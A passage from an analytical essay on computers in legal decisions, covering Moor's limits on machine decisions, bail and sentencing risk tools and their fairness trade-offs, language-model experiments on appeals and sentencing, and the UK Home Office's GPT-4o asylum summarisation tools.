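Moor's answer to the question in his title also depends on separating goals from the means of reaching them. He first considers some simpler limits and finds exceptions to all of them. A rule that computers should never make decisions that people want to make would be too strict if a computer's diagnoses saved many lives. A rule against giving computers any decision that people make better would leave workers doing tasks so dull or dangerous that a slightly worse machine would be preferable. The rule that people must always be able to override the computer fails in the case of the safer car. Moor concludes that one should judge each use of a computer by whether it serves human goals better than the alternative.

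This leaves one thing that computers should never decide, namely "what our basic goals and values (and priorities among them) should be". His examples are promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. People judge everything else by these goals, and by definition have no further goals by which to judge a change in them. If a computer decided that consistency was a mark of bad reasoning, or that the welfare of computers came before that of humans, people would have no record or deeper justification to test the decision against.

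Moor thinks his prohibition leaves computers plenty to do, because people rarely change their basic goals. This seems right for landing an aircraft, where everyone wants the same thing. It seems too optimistic about sentencing, because his prohibition also covers priorities among basic values. Whoever sentences the car thief has to set such priorities when deciding how far his youth should count as a danger and how far as an excuse. A judge may make this decision several times in a morning, rather than once in a lifetime as Moor's picture suggests.

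Deborah Johnson (2025) raises a more general objection in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*. She argues that nobody could keep to Moor's limit, because values are bound up with the decisions that computers already make. On her view, people can't hand the computing to a machine without handing over some of the values too.

The examples above at least partly support her. An asylum threshold reflects a judgement about which error is worse, and a risk tool that predicts rearrest reflects a judgement that rearrest is the outcome to worry about. Even a camera's program line reflects somebody's view that a blurred cyclist is worse than a blurred background.

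Moor could reply that people made all these choices, and that a computer applying a priority hasn't set it, just as a thermostat doesn't decide how warm a house should be. This is a good reply for some systems, since a citizen who thinks the local matrix for the PSA is too harsh knows which officials to complain to. It is less convincing for a system that has learned from thousands of old sentences how much a defendant's youth should count against him. The judges who gave those sentences were deciding individual cases, and neither they nor anyone since chose that weight.

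## Can computers make better sentencing decisions than judges?

People who want computers to help with sentencing tend to claim both that computers are better than judges at predicting who will commit another crime and that computers would choose better sentences. Fairly good evidence supports the first claim, at least for bail decisions. The second is much harder to test, because a sentence serves several aims and a prediction is relevant to only some of them.

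### How well risk scores predict

Accuracy, the share of a tool's predictions that come true, can be a misleading measure of how good the tool is. A tool that always predicts "no" when asked whether an arrestee will reoffend is useless, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that it will be right more than 95 percent of the time if fewer than 5 percent of arrestees reoffend.

Researchers therefore often use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with a tie counting as half. For example, suppose five defendants are released. Two of them, with scores of 6 and 3, reoffend, and the other three, with scores of 4, 2 and 1, do not. There are six ways to pair a person who reoffended with one who didn't. The person with a 6 outscores all three who didn't reoffend,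 and the person with a 3 outscores two of them. The tool has ordered five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

Real tools do worse than this one. In the reviews collected by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Nine sentencing tools ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. An older analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 is clearly better than chance, but it ranks the wrong person as the higher risk in three pairs out of ten, which leaves a lot of room for error in any one case.

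The AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. If a tool halved every probability, the defendants would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change, but a judge would read "30 percent" when the true figure was 60. Researchers can check this kind of accuracy, called calibration, by comparing the predicted rates with the actual rates. Very few of the studies report it.

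None of these figures shows whether people would do better. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that laypeople given a short description of a defendant predicted reoffending about as accurately as statistical tools. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but in three other datasets the algorithms predicted more accurately than people. The gap was especially wide when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback, so the experiments without it resemble a courtroom more closely.

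Even these experiments may overstate how well people decide, because participants see a tidy list of relevant facts. A judge has police reports, victims' statements and a defendant in front of her, and she may use less of this than she believes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail in which a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of about three quarters of the participants.

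### The bail judges of New York

The best-known comparison with real judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They chose bail because the law there gave judges only one question to answer, whether the defendant would return to court. For New York, they generally use "crime" to mean failure to appear.

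According to the 2017 working-paper version, the researchers had records of about 758,000 defendants who faced a release decision. They trained a model made up of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The model used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. Its AUC was 0.707, similar to that of much simpler tools.

That number alone is not enough to tell whether the model would improve on the judges. Even an excellent model could add nothing if judges already ranked defendants perfectly, and a poor one would help if they released people at random. So the researchers looked at whom the judges had released. The model gave the riskiest 1 percent of defendants a 62.6 percent chance of failing to appear. Judges released nearly half of them, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear.

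The judges might have known this and released them anyway because they thought jail before trial was a very serious harm. To find out, the researchers compared strict and lenient judges in New York, where defendants get whichever judge is working that day. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If a strict judge simply has a lower tolerance for risk, she should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, and then the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release.

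The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The stricter group could have drawn all its extra detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from there. These extra detentions cut failures to appear by 9.9 percent. Jailing the same number of people, starting with those the model rated riskiest, would have cut failures to appear by 20.1 percent.

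This comparison avoids much of the problem of selective labels, described earlier, in which nobody can see what jailed defendants would have done if free. The researchers start with people whom lenient judges released, whose behaviour is known, and consider only which of them a stricter judge should have jailed. The comparison assumes that the lenient judges were not unusually good at spotting hidden danger. To test this, the researchers trained a model on the people whom lenient judges released. Its predictions for the people whom stricter judges released matched how those people behaved.

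The famous figures come from a simulation that goes further and lets the model decide every case, so it also releases people whom the judges jailed. At the judges' own release rate, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent. When crime was instead kept at the same level, it jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people. The researchers couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they estimated this from similar defendants whom judges had released. If judges jailed people because of warning signs missing from the records, these estimates would make the model look better than it is.

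Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested the very pessimistic assumption that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear if released. The estimated reduction in crime fell to 58.3 percent of the original figure and the estimated reduction in jailing to 44.2 percent, leaving reductions of roughly 14 and 19 percent. These gains remain largely because most of the benefit comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose behaviour after release is on record.

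The researchers also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behavior. Releasing defendants in the order this model ranked them gave better results than the judges achieved. The model would have done worse than the judges if their departures from their usual pattern had reflected useful private knowledge. Those departures seem to have resulted more often from moods, appearances or striking details of a case that led to worse decisions. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky people charged with minor offenses and treating safer people charged with serious offenses as dangerous.

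All this assumes that judges would always follow the model, and the researchers say they do not propose handing it the decision. The judges had also seen a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the study compared the model with people who already had some help. In a national dataset of felony defendants from 1990 to 2009, where the outcome included rearrest, the gains were smaller but still large, at 18.8 percent less crime or 24.5 percent fewer people in jail.

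*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) studies the same city and makes weaker assumptions about what judges want. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may be mistaken, but she may also have different values or better information. The 2022 version of the article tests, for each judge, whether any combination of values and private information could explain her decisions. The test must restrict the values a judge can hold, because otherwise some set of values could explain any decision. Under one such restriction, a judge may care about a defendant's race for its own sake, but treats his record of missed hearings only as evidence of what he will do next.

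For at least 20 percent of judges, no such explanation works. Their predictions respond too little to the difference between very safe and very risky defendants. Replacing these judges with an algorithm only for the defendants at the two extremes does at least as well as the existing system, and up to 20 percent better on a measure that combines missed hearings with detention. Replacing the judges in all cases is riskier. Rambachan finds that it could make the result up to 25 percent worse, depending on how much weight society gives to each harm.

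These findings also don't apply to every tool, so a court can't use one tool's results to justify buying another. The PSA is a short list of points, and no court was using Kleinberg's model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of unaided judges, the PSA made more errors and would have imposed cash bail too often.

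### Equal precision, unequal errors

A tool could beat the judges on average and still treat one group of defendants worse than another. This became a public dispute in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both could be right about the numbers, and each was using a reasonable definition of fairness.

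In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B will reoffend. A tool flags some people in each group as high risk. In both groups, 70 percent of the people it flags will reoffend (its precision), and it flags 70 percent of the people who will reoffend (its recall).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
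| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Precision | 350 / 500 = 70% | 140 / 200 = 70% |
| Recall | 350 / 500 = 70% | 140 / 200 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 60 / 800 = 7.5% |

Among people who would not reoffend, members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to be flagged as high-risk. This happens even though the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups and flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both.

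The general formula makes the cause visible. Call the reoffending rate b, the recall r and the precision v. The tool correctly flags a share r × b of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1 − v) / v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who won't reoffend, 1 − b, gives the false positive rate:

False positive rate = r × (1 − v) / v × b / (1 − b)

If two groups have the same r and v, only the last fraction can differ. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. Their false positive rates can then be equal only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

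One could insist on equal false positive rates and give up something else. If the tool may flag no more than 7.5 percent of the harmless people in group A and its precision stays at 70 percent, it can correctly flag only about 88 of the 500 reoffenders. If instead the false positive rate in group B rises to 30 percent and the recall stays the same, the tool correctly flags 140 reoffenders there but wrongly flags 240 other people. Most of its flags in group B are then wrong, and few people in that group would consider this fairer.

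The arithmetic proves that no imperfect tool can equalise all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. This is also true of judges, though their errors are harder to tabulate. The arithmetic doesn't prove that COMPAS was fair, or that the reoffending rates in the data were accurate. If the police watch group A's neighbourhoods more closely, part of the difference between 50 and 20 percent may come from the closer policing, and even a perfectly computed score will reproduce it.

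The choice between the measures is a moral one. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has good reason to care about the false positive rate, because it measures how often people like him are wrongly flagged. Precision matters more to a judge, who sees only the flag and needs to know how often it is right. The most common test in the research reflects the judge's concern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies, most of which found pretrial tools about equally valid across racial groups, while three found them less valid for defendants of colour. They add that a test based on error rates might have given a different answer.

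Judges are not neutral either. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used New York's near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct for Black and white defendants. They attribute two thirds of the gap in release rates to the release decisions rather than to differences in risk. In Kleinberg's main simulation, the model left minority defendants' share of the jail population almost unchanged, at about 90 percent, and a constrained version reduced the disparities while still lowering crime. Bias in a tool is therefore a reason to repair or reject that tool, but not by itself a reason to prefer a judge.

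### Why success on bail doesn't transfer to sentencing

Suppose a judge gives a short sentence to a young man with a high risk score and a longer one to an older man with a low score. She may have predicted their behaviour perfectly well, but given the older man more time because he had robbed his employer of thousands, while the younger one had taken a bicycle and confessed. A researcher who looked only at reoffending might still conclude that she had ranked the two the wrong way round.

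Kleinberg and colleagues make this point themselves to warn against overusing their results. They call the problem "omitted payoffs". A decision has aims that the prediction leaves out, so a machine can do better than judges on the aim it measures but worse on the others. Sentencing also involves deterrence, retribution and remorse, which their data do not record. They write that it would be "foolish" to think that predicting reoffending is enough to improve sentences.

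The second difference concerns cause and effect. Jail before trial obviously keeps a defendant from running away, so the judge only needs to know how likely he is to run. At sentencing, she needs to know how a punishment will affect him. A car thief with a 60 percent risk of reoffending might be less likely to steal after two years in prison, or he might lose his job, make friends with more serious criminals and become more likely to steal. His risk score is the same in either case. Even if a tool perfectly predicted reoffending under past sentencing practice, a judge couldn't tell from its predictions which new sentence would prevent it.

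Whether a risk tool counts as a success depends on the goal, as Virginia's experience shows. The state's legislature introduced one to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In a simulation by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as tentative, following the tool's advice every time would have led to shorter sentences and fewer prisoners, but slightly more reoffending. Yi-Jen Ho, who led the study described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, concludes more optimistically that following such advice reduces both imprisonment and reoffending, though racial bias persisted. If Stevenson and Doleac are right, the tool did what the legislature wanted, but a voter who cares mainly about crime could still call it a failure.

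### A language model decides an appeal

A risk score can't weigh an offender's remorse against the gravity of his crime, because remorse isn't among its inputs. A large language model can at least read the whole case file and write a decision with reasons. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, with an experiment that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges.

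The case was an appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a general, had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. The experiment used four versions of the case. In two, an earlier appeal ruling did not require such proof, which favoured upholding the conviction. In the other two, a different ruling required it, which favoured reversal. The versions also varied details about the defendant that were not supposed to affect the legal question. He was either a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or a Serb who mocked the court and showed no remorse.

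Sympathy for the defendant affected the judges a great deal. When precedent supported the conviction, they upheld it every time for the unsympathetic defendant but only 40 percent of the time for the sympathetic one. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times and upheld the conviction 24 times for one defendant and 25 times for the other. It mentioned precedent in 99 percent of its written reasons, compared with 61 percent for the judges. No judge mentioned sympathy. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of the decision they had recorded. GPT-4o never made this mistake, but the judges had only an hour.

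The model upheld convictions 22 percentage points less often when precedent pointed to reversal, but it still upheld about three quarters of them. Posner and Saran suspect a general bias towards the lower court, perhaps because most appeals in the model's training data failed. The human judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when precedent was on his side than when it was against him. This is hard to explain except as chance, since the 31 judges were split among four versions, with only about eight in each.

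Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o more like the judges. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed that work as irrelevant. They also asked it to adopt legal realism, the view that judges do and sometimes should look beyond the formal rules. In the version where the defendant was sympathetic and precedent was against him, it still upheld the conviction every time, adding only that the existing rule was good policy.

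They also ran the test on newer models. Twelve of the fourteen additional runs came out closer to a group of law students, who had followed precedent and ignored sympathy, than to the judges. Sympathy didn't affect the decisions of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, and they were much further from the judges' than GPT-4o's had been. The exception was GPT-4.1, whose results depended on its temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its word choice. At one temperature it responded to sympathy and came very close to the judges. At a slightly lower one it didn't respond to sympathy and tended to rule against precedent. A court that adopted such a model would also be choosing a judicial philosophy, possibly by leaving the temperature at the manufacturer's default.

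Posner and Saran suggest that newer models detected the details that made the defendant sympathetic because they could read all the documents, while GPT-4o had to work partly from summaries. This can't be the whole explanation, because those details were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### Should a sentencing judge feel sympathy?

Posner and Saran doubt that the model was the better judge. They argue that it decided like a student, and that hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than experienced professionals. This argument is weaker than it looks, because experience can improve a person's work overall and still leave her with bad habits, just as a veteran driver may handle ice better than a learner and check his mirrors less often. The judges may be better than students at running a trial or spotting a lying witness, neither of which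 the experiment tested.

Their better argument is that rules sometimes produce results nearly everyone finds wrong, and judges can avoid those results by departing from the rules, while a model that always follows them cannot. Yet if the 31 judges were doing this, they did not say so. They gave legal reasons, so neither the prosecution nor a higher court could have challenged the consideration that seems to have influenced them.

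The law often makes remorse relevant to sentencing. A judge deciding whether a general is guilty should usually ignore what he did for peace ten years later, but a judge deciding how long to imprison him may have to consider it. Disregarding such facts made GPT-4o look like a careful lawyer on appeal, but could make it a bad sentencer if the habit carried over. The experiment didn't test whether it would, because GPT-4o could only affirm or reverse.

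The experiment also can't show whether a judge who was lenient to the remorseful defendant was responding to his regret, his nationality or both, because that defendant was always a Croat and the unrepentant one always a Serb. Judges should give weight to regret and none to nationality. But they see only how regret is expressed, so their sympathy may respond to a defendant's performance as well as to his real circumstances. An articulate defendant with a good lawyer can express regret well, while a frightened nineteen-year-old may stare at the floor and look as if he doesn't care.

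### Tests of sentence length

Several recent studies have models choose an actual sentence. Judges are easy to beat on consistency, because they disagree with each other a lot. This disagreement is hard to measure, partly because no two real cases are identical. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2026) avoids that problem by using a six-and-a-half-hour Polish exam for early-career judges, whose careers are at stake. Several hundred of them sentence the same crime from the same detailed file, so differences between their sentences can't come from differences between cases. The University of Cambridge, where the researcher was a doctoral student, compared punishment to roulette in its account of the work.

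*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

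The first finding matters, because two people who commit the same crime in the same way shouldn't get very different sentences depending on which judge is on duty. The conclusion about accuracy doesn't follow. According to the study, a model that is closer to the judges' mean than the judges themselves are is also closer to any plausible correct answer, but that holds only if the mean is about right. If five judges give the same offender 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, their mean is 6 and they are 2.4 years away from it on average. A model that always gives 7 is only 1 year away, so it counts as more accurate by this test. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the model is off by 3 years and the judges by 2.8 on average.

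*Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study using real cases, found that models' sentences correlated strongly with those of the courts, and that repeated runs and different models agreed closely. The correlation suggests that the models rank cases by seriousness much as judges do, but their sentences could still be the wrong length, since a model that doubled every court sentence would correlate perfectly.

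Some tests of sentencing work without knowing the correct sentence. A researcher can change a fact that ought to make no difference and see whether the sentence changes. If it does, at least one of the two sentences is wrong, even if nobody can say which. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* varied defendants' sexual orientation in this way and collected 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models. On average, heterosexual defendants received longer sentences than LGBTQ defendants. The gap was concentrated in scenarios where orientation was prominent, and certain prompts reduced it but didn't remove it. This is probably the opposite of the bias we would expect if models simply repeated old prejudices. A court therefore has to test a model for bias, because it can't predict the model's biases from its own past ones.

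*LLMs on Trial* (2025) examined 16 models and found inconsistency, bias and uneven errors across them. Demographic labels produced the strongest biases. Neither newer nor larger models were significantly fairer. Models that predicted sentences more accurately tended to be more biased, as did more consistent models. The link between accuracy and bias is what one would expect if the real sentences were biased. A court therefore can't assume that the most accurate or most consistent model will be fair.

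Agreement among models can also mislead. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 questions about what is reasonable to people and to models. People's answers varied widely, while the models' answers were tightly clustered. The two distributions differed significantly on 23 questions, though the separation was very large on only four. On a question about the detention of immigrants, the model's answer was higher in about 94 percent of all possible pairings of a model's answer with a person's. Anyone who asked only the models might have mistaken their near-unanimity for a consensus.

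When judges disagree, some defendants get unfairly long sentences and others unfairly short ones, but people can also see from the disagreement that something is wrong. A defendant's lawyer can point out that the court next door gives sentences half as long for the same offence. If every court used one model that was two years too harsh, every defendant would get two extra years, and their lawyers would have no other court to compare with. The mistake would be easier to correct, since one change to the model would apply in every court at once. But someone would first have to argue that the sentences were too long, without any outcome to prove it.

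## What are computers doing in asylum decisions?

American asylum lawyers have long been able to compare judges, and the differences are enormous. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared adjudicators who worked in the same office and heard claims from the same country. One immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants, while a colleague granted it to 88 percent. In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68 percent. No two claims are identical, but the Miami judges' cases probably did not differ enough to explain the gap between them.

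Computers are appealing partly because they could treat like cases alike. But asylum offices today mostly use software for more modest tasks, such as searching and summarising. The research that comes closest to automating the decision itself has mainly shown how arbitrary human decisions are.

### What a forecast shows

About ten years after *Refugee Roulette*, the economist Daniel Chen and his colleagues trained models on American immigration court records. The models forecast outcomes with about 80 percent accuracy from facts such as the applicant's nationality, the hearing location and the judge. One version used only the nationality and the judge, so it could forecast the outcome on the day the case opened, before the applicant had testified.

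A program that forecasts decisions this accurately may still be unable to tell who is a refugee. Suppose two judges each hear 100 claims, and half of the claimants before each judge are refugees. The lenient judge grants 90 claims and the strict one grants 10. A program that forecasts a grant for everyone before the lenient judge and a refusal for everyone before the strict one will correctly predict 180 of the 200 decisions, or 90 percent. If the same forecasts were used to identify refugees, they would be right for only 50 of the 100 claimants before each judge, which is no better than tossing a coin. Even if the lenient judge accepted all 50 refugees, and all 10 people the strict judge accepted were refugees, each judge would have decided only 60 claims correctly.

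Some of the real models' accuracy is harmless. Nationality ought to matter, because some governments persecute far more people than others. A program can also be right fairly often by always predicting the more common outcome. But any accuracy it gains from the judge's name is worrying.

A system trained to make decisions from such records would learn the judges' habits along with the law. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, argues that it could also add its own biases through proxy discrimination, in which a model relies on a seemingly neutral fact, such as a postcode, that correlates with race or gender. The usual remedy in bail or lending is to leave sensitive facts out of the data, but this would work badly in asylum, where a claimant's ethnicity or religion may be the reason for the persecution and so the basis of the claim.

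Past decisions can still be useful to people looking for mistakes in them. Rehaag (2026), in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, used AI tools, with human checks, to read nearly 29,000 published Canadian refugee decisions. Under a law of March 2026, people who claim asylum more than a year after first entering Canada no longer get a full hearing with an appeal. Instead, an immigration officer typically decides the case on paper. The government defended the change partly by arguing that genuine refugees claim promptly.

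Rehaag found that about one claimant in nine in the published record had waited longer than a year to make a claim, and that claims based on gender or sexual orientation were significantly overrepresented among these late claims. Appeal bodies and courts overturned refusals of late claims based on gender or sexual orientation more often than refusals of other late claims. Late claims on other grounds did somewhat worse on review than timely ones, which gives the government's premise a little support. A successful appeal doesn't prove that someone is a refugee, but it is one of the few signs of error that an asylum system records. Rehaag's software collected these outcomes without deciding anyone's claim.

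### How well British caseworkers decide

British officials mark a sample of one another's asylum decisions, but they can judge a decision only by what is in the file. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the independent borders inspector, counted 54 percent of the decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 as satisfactory, against a target of 75 percent. Another 40 percent were unsatisfactory but reached the correct outcome, and 6 percent were wrong. In its own analysis for the same period, the Home Office counted 62 percent as satisfactory, and Tuckett's inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

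Tuckett's explanation is mainly about staffing and management, not technology. The Home Office had quickly hired hundreds of caseworkers without testing them for the skills the job needs, and people typically left after about 11 months. Of the decision-makers who answered his survey, 84 percent thought that senior managers put quantity before quality. The department expected interviews to take two hours, but more than half took longer. Inspectors found files in which the interviewer had asked the claimant to limit his answers, and a summary of such an interview can't include what the claimant didn't get to say.

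Some caseworkers had already used AI without permission. Inspectors found evidence that they had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for interviews and decision letters, although the rules don't allow Copilot there. In the survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones. This is a fair argument for providing approved tools, since caseworkers without them may use language models in decisions anyway, with no record of what text the models produced.

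### The two British tools in trials

Asylum Policy Search is a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in a claimant's country. All asylum decision-makers had access to it from July 2025. Asylum Case Summarisation, which condenses interview transcripts, reached all caseworkers in April 2026. In October 2026, the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published a critical investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. It reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, the 2024 model that Posner and Saran tested on a war crimes appeal.

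The main argument for the tools is that they save time. George Shirley, a Home Office director, told the radio station LBC that 90,686 cases were waiting for a first decision, and that the tools would together save about an hour on each. That comes to about 44 years of full-time work. The hour is made up of 23 minutes for the summaries and 37 for the policy search. The Home Office measured these savings in two separate pilots in different offices in 2024, so nobody had tested the combined saving.

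In the summarisation pilot, summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32 percent, which implies that they took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Specialists read every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot thus measured how caseworkers did with summaries that specialists had already approved, and the 23-minute saving does not account for the time specialists spent checking them.

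Only 26 people answered the user survey, and six of them (23 percent) were not fully confident in the summaries they received. Just 11 thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, though 17 wanted to keep using them. Byline Times (2025) cites a worse result that the published evaluation doesn't mention. The news service Context reported that half of the caseworkers who tried the tool said it had given them incorrect information.

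The Home Office also concluded that the tool made decisions neither better nor worse. Reviewers had found a similar share of satisfactory decisions in both groups, and blamed none of the unsatisfactory ones on the tool. But only 334 cases were logged in the test group and 95 in the comparison group. Even if the reviewers had marked every case, chance could easily have produced a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the groups, so a real decline of several points might have gone undetected. The reviewers also recorded their marks in the database whose figures Tuckett's inspectors later couldn't reconcile. The evaluation warned that the pilots were small and recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

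Users trusted the policy search somewhat more, but it was less popular. Of 39 users who answered, 79 percent were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, but only 54 percent would have continued to use it. Tuckett later found that its effectiveness and reliability varied.

### What happened after the rollout

Once every caseworker had the summarisation tool, specialists checked a sample of summaries instead of reading them all. Illingworth, who has studied documents the Home Office released under freedom of information law, reports that 139 of the 203 summaries checked passed and 45 failed, with no stated result for the other 19. Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed again.

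The second reviewers failed 30 of 56 summaries, but they were looking only at summaries that somebody had already doubted. Those 30 failures are 15 percent of the whole sample, while the 45 at the first review are 22 percent. The Open Rights Group calls both rates significantly higher than the 9 percent in the pilot, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They are higher, but the specialists may not have been measuring the same thing. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or had gaps. After the rollout, a summary failed if the specialists thought it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gave it a low mark for factual consistency. A summary could therefore fail without containing a false statement, or pass with a serious gap.

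The Open Rights Group also reported that specialists had checked 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. That figure is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. Critics estimated roughly 70,000 by multiplying an average monthly caseload of 17,515 by four. But the backlog of cases awaiting a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025, so the number of summaries may be much lower. If it was 20,000, specialists checked about 1 percent.

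A small share can also give a good estimate. If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the first-review failure rate among all summaries is probably between 16 and 28 percent, however many there are. But a small sample can't help the claimants whose summaries nobody checked, or show whether the tool does worse with certain languages or kinds of claim. If there were 20,000 summaries and the lower failure rate of 15 percent applied, caseworkers would have received about 3,000 that were unfit for use. Yet the inbox where they can report bad summaries got seven messages in four months, according to Illingworth. Caseworkers must either seldom notice bad summaries or seldom report them.

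In April 2026 Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that specialists were still testing the policy search after its rollout. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. The Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42 percent lower than in the same period in 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29 percent. The tools may not have caused the slowdown, since caseworkers were leaving in large numbers and an office that has cleared its simpler cases will take longer over the rest. Still, the figures don't support the promised savings, and the Home Office has not yet published the updated evaluations it says it is committed to.

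### How a missing detail changes a decision

Suppose a claimant tells an official on arrival that the police in his country held him for a week. At his main interview, months later, he says it was four days. He explains that his wife counted the days, and that it felt like a week to him because he was in a cellar without a window. The summary reads, "The claimant was detained by police for four days."

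The applicant did say this, so the summary is accurate. But the officer's file now contains two different lengths for the same detention, and the officer may write in the refusal letter that the applicant gave inconsistent accounts of a central event.

Officers don't put numbers on such judgements, but doing so shows how much the missing explanation matters. Before she notices the discrepancy, the officer is 60 percent sure that the detention happened. She thinks a man who had invented it would change its length between interviews in four cases out of ten, compared with one in ten for an honest man who could count the days. The discrepancy is therefore four times as likely if he is lying. Her odds that the detention happened fall from 60:40 to 60:160, so she is now only 27 percent sure.

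If she knows about the cellar, she will expect an honest man to change his estimate about as often as a liar would. The discrepancy is then not evidence either way, and she remains 60 percent sure. Whether she believes him therefore depends on one sentence in a transcript that may run to 50 pages.

The Home Office's marking form would probably not catch this. Illingworth explains that one of the form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. The pilot summaries also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. An officer who suspected a gap would have had to search the transcript for the cellar herself.

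### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office answers that the caseworker should have read the transcript anyway. Its spokesperson told *WIRED* that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Norris told Parliament that routine quality reviews check whether the caseworker has considered all the documents in a claim.

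Illingworth objects that caseworkers saved the 23 minutes on reading transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This doesn't quite follow, because people read a long document faster when they know roughly what it contains. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that pointed them to the basis of the claim. But they could have saved the same time by reading every page more quickly or by skipping a third of them, and the Home Office has published nothing that shows which they did. Any system that leaves the final decision to a human raises the same question of whether a duty to read everything works as a safeguard.

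Claimants are poorly placed to help. Norris confirmed that the department doesn't tell them about its tools or processes, and that AI had not changed this. This has some logic, since an officer who works from a colleague's notes doesn't announce it either. A refused claimant also gets reasons, which his lawyer can compare with the transcript on appeal. The man from the cellar might well win that way, after months of waiting. Showing him the summary before the decision would be simpler, because he is the person most likely to notice what is missing. In March 2026, lawyers commissioned by the Open Rights Group concluded that using the tools may breach duties of fairness, data protection and equality, as Electronic Immigration Network reported.

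AI may also be used in the appeal. Training materials encourage British immigration judges to use it to outline cases, summarise bundles of evidence and list the disputed issues, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. If a tribunal's summary also left out the cellar, the judge would start from the same incomplete story as the first decision-maker.

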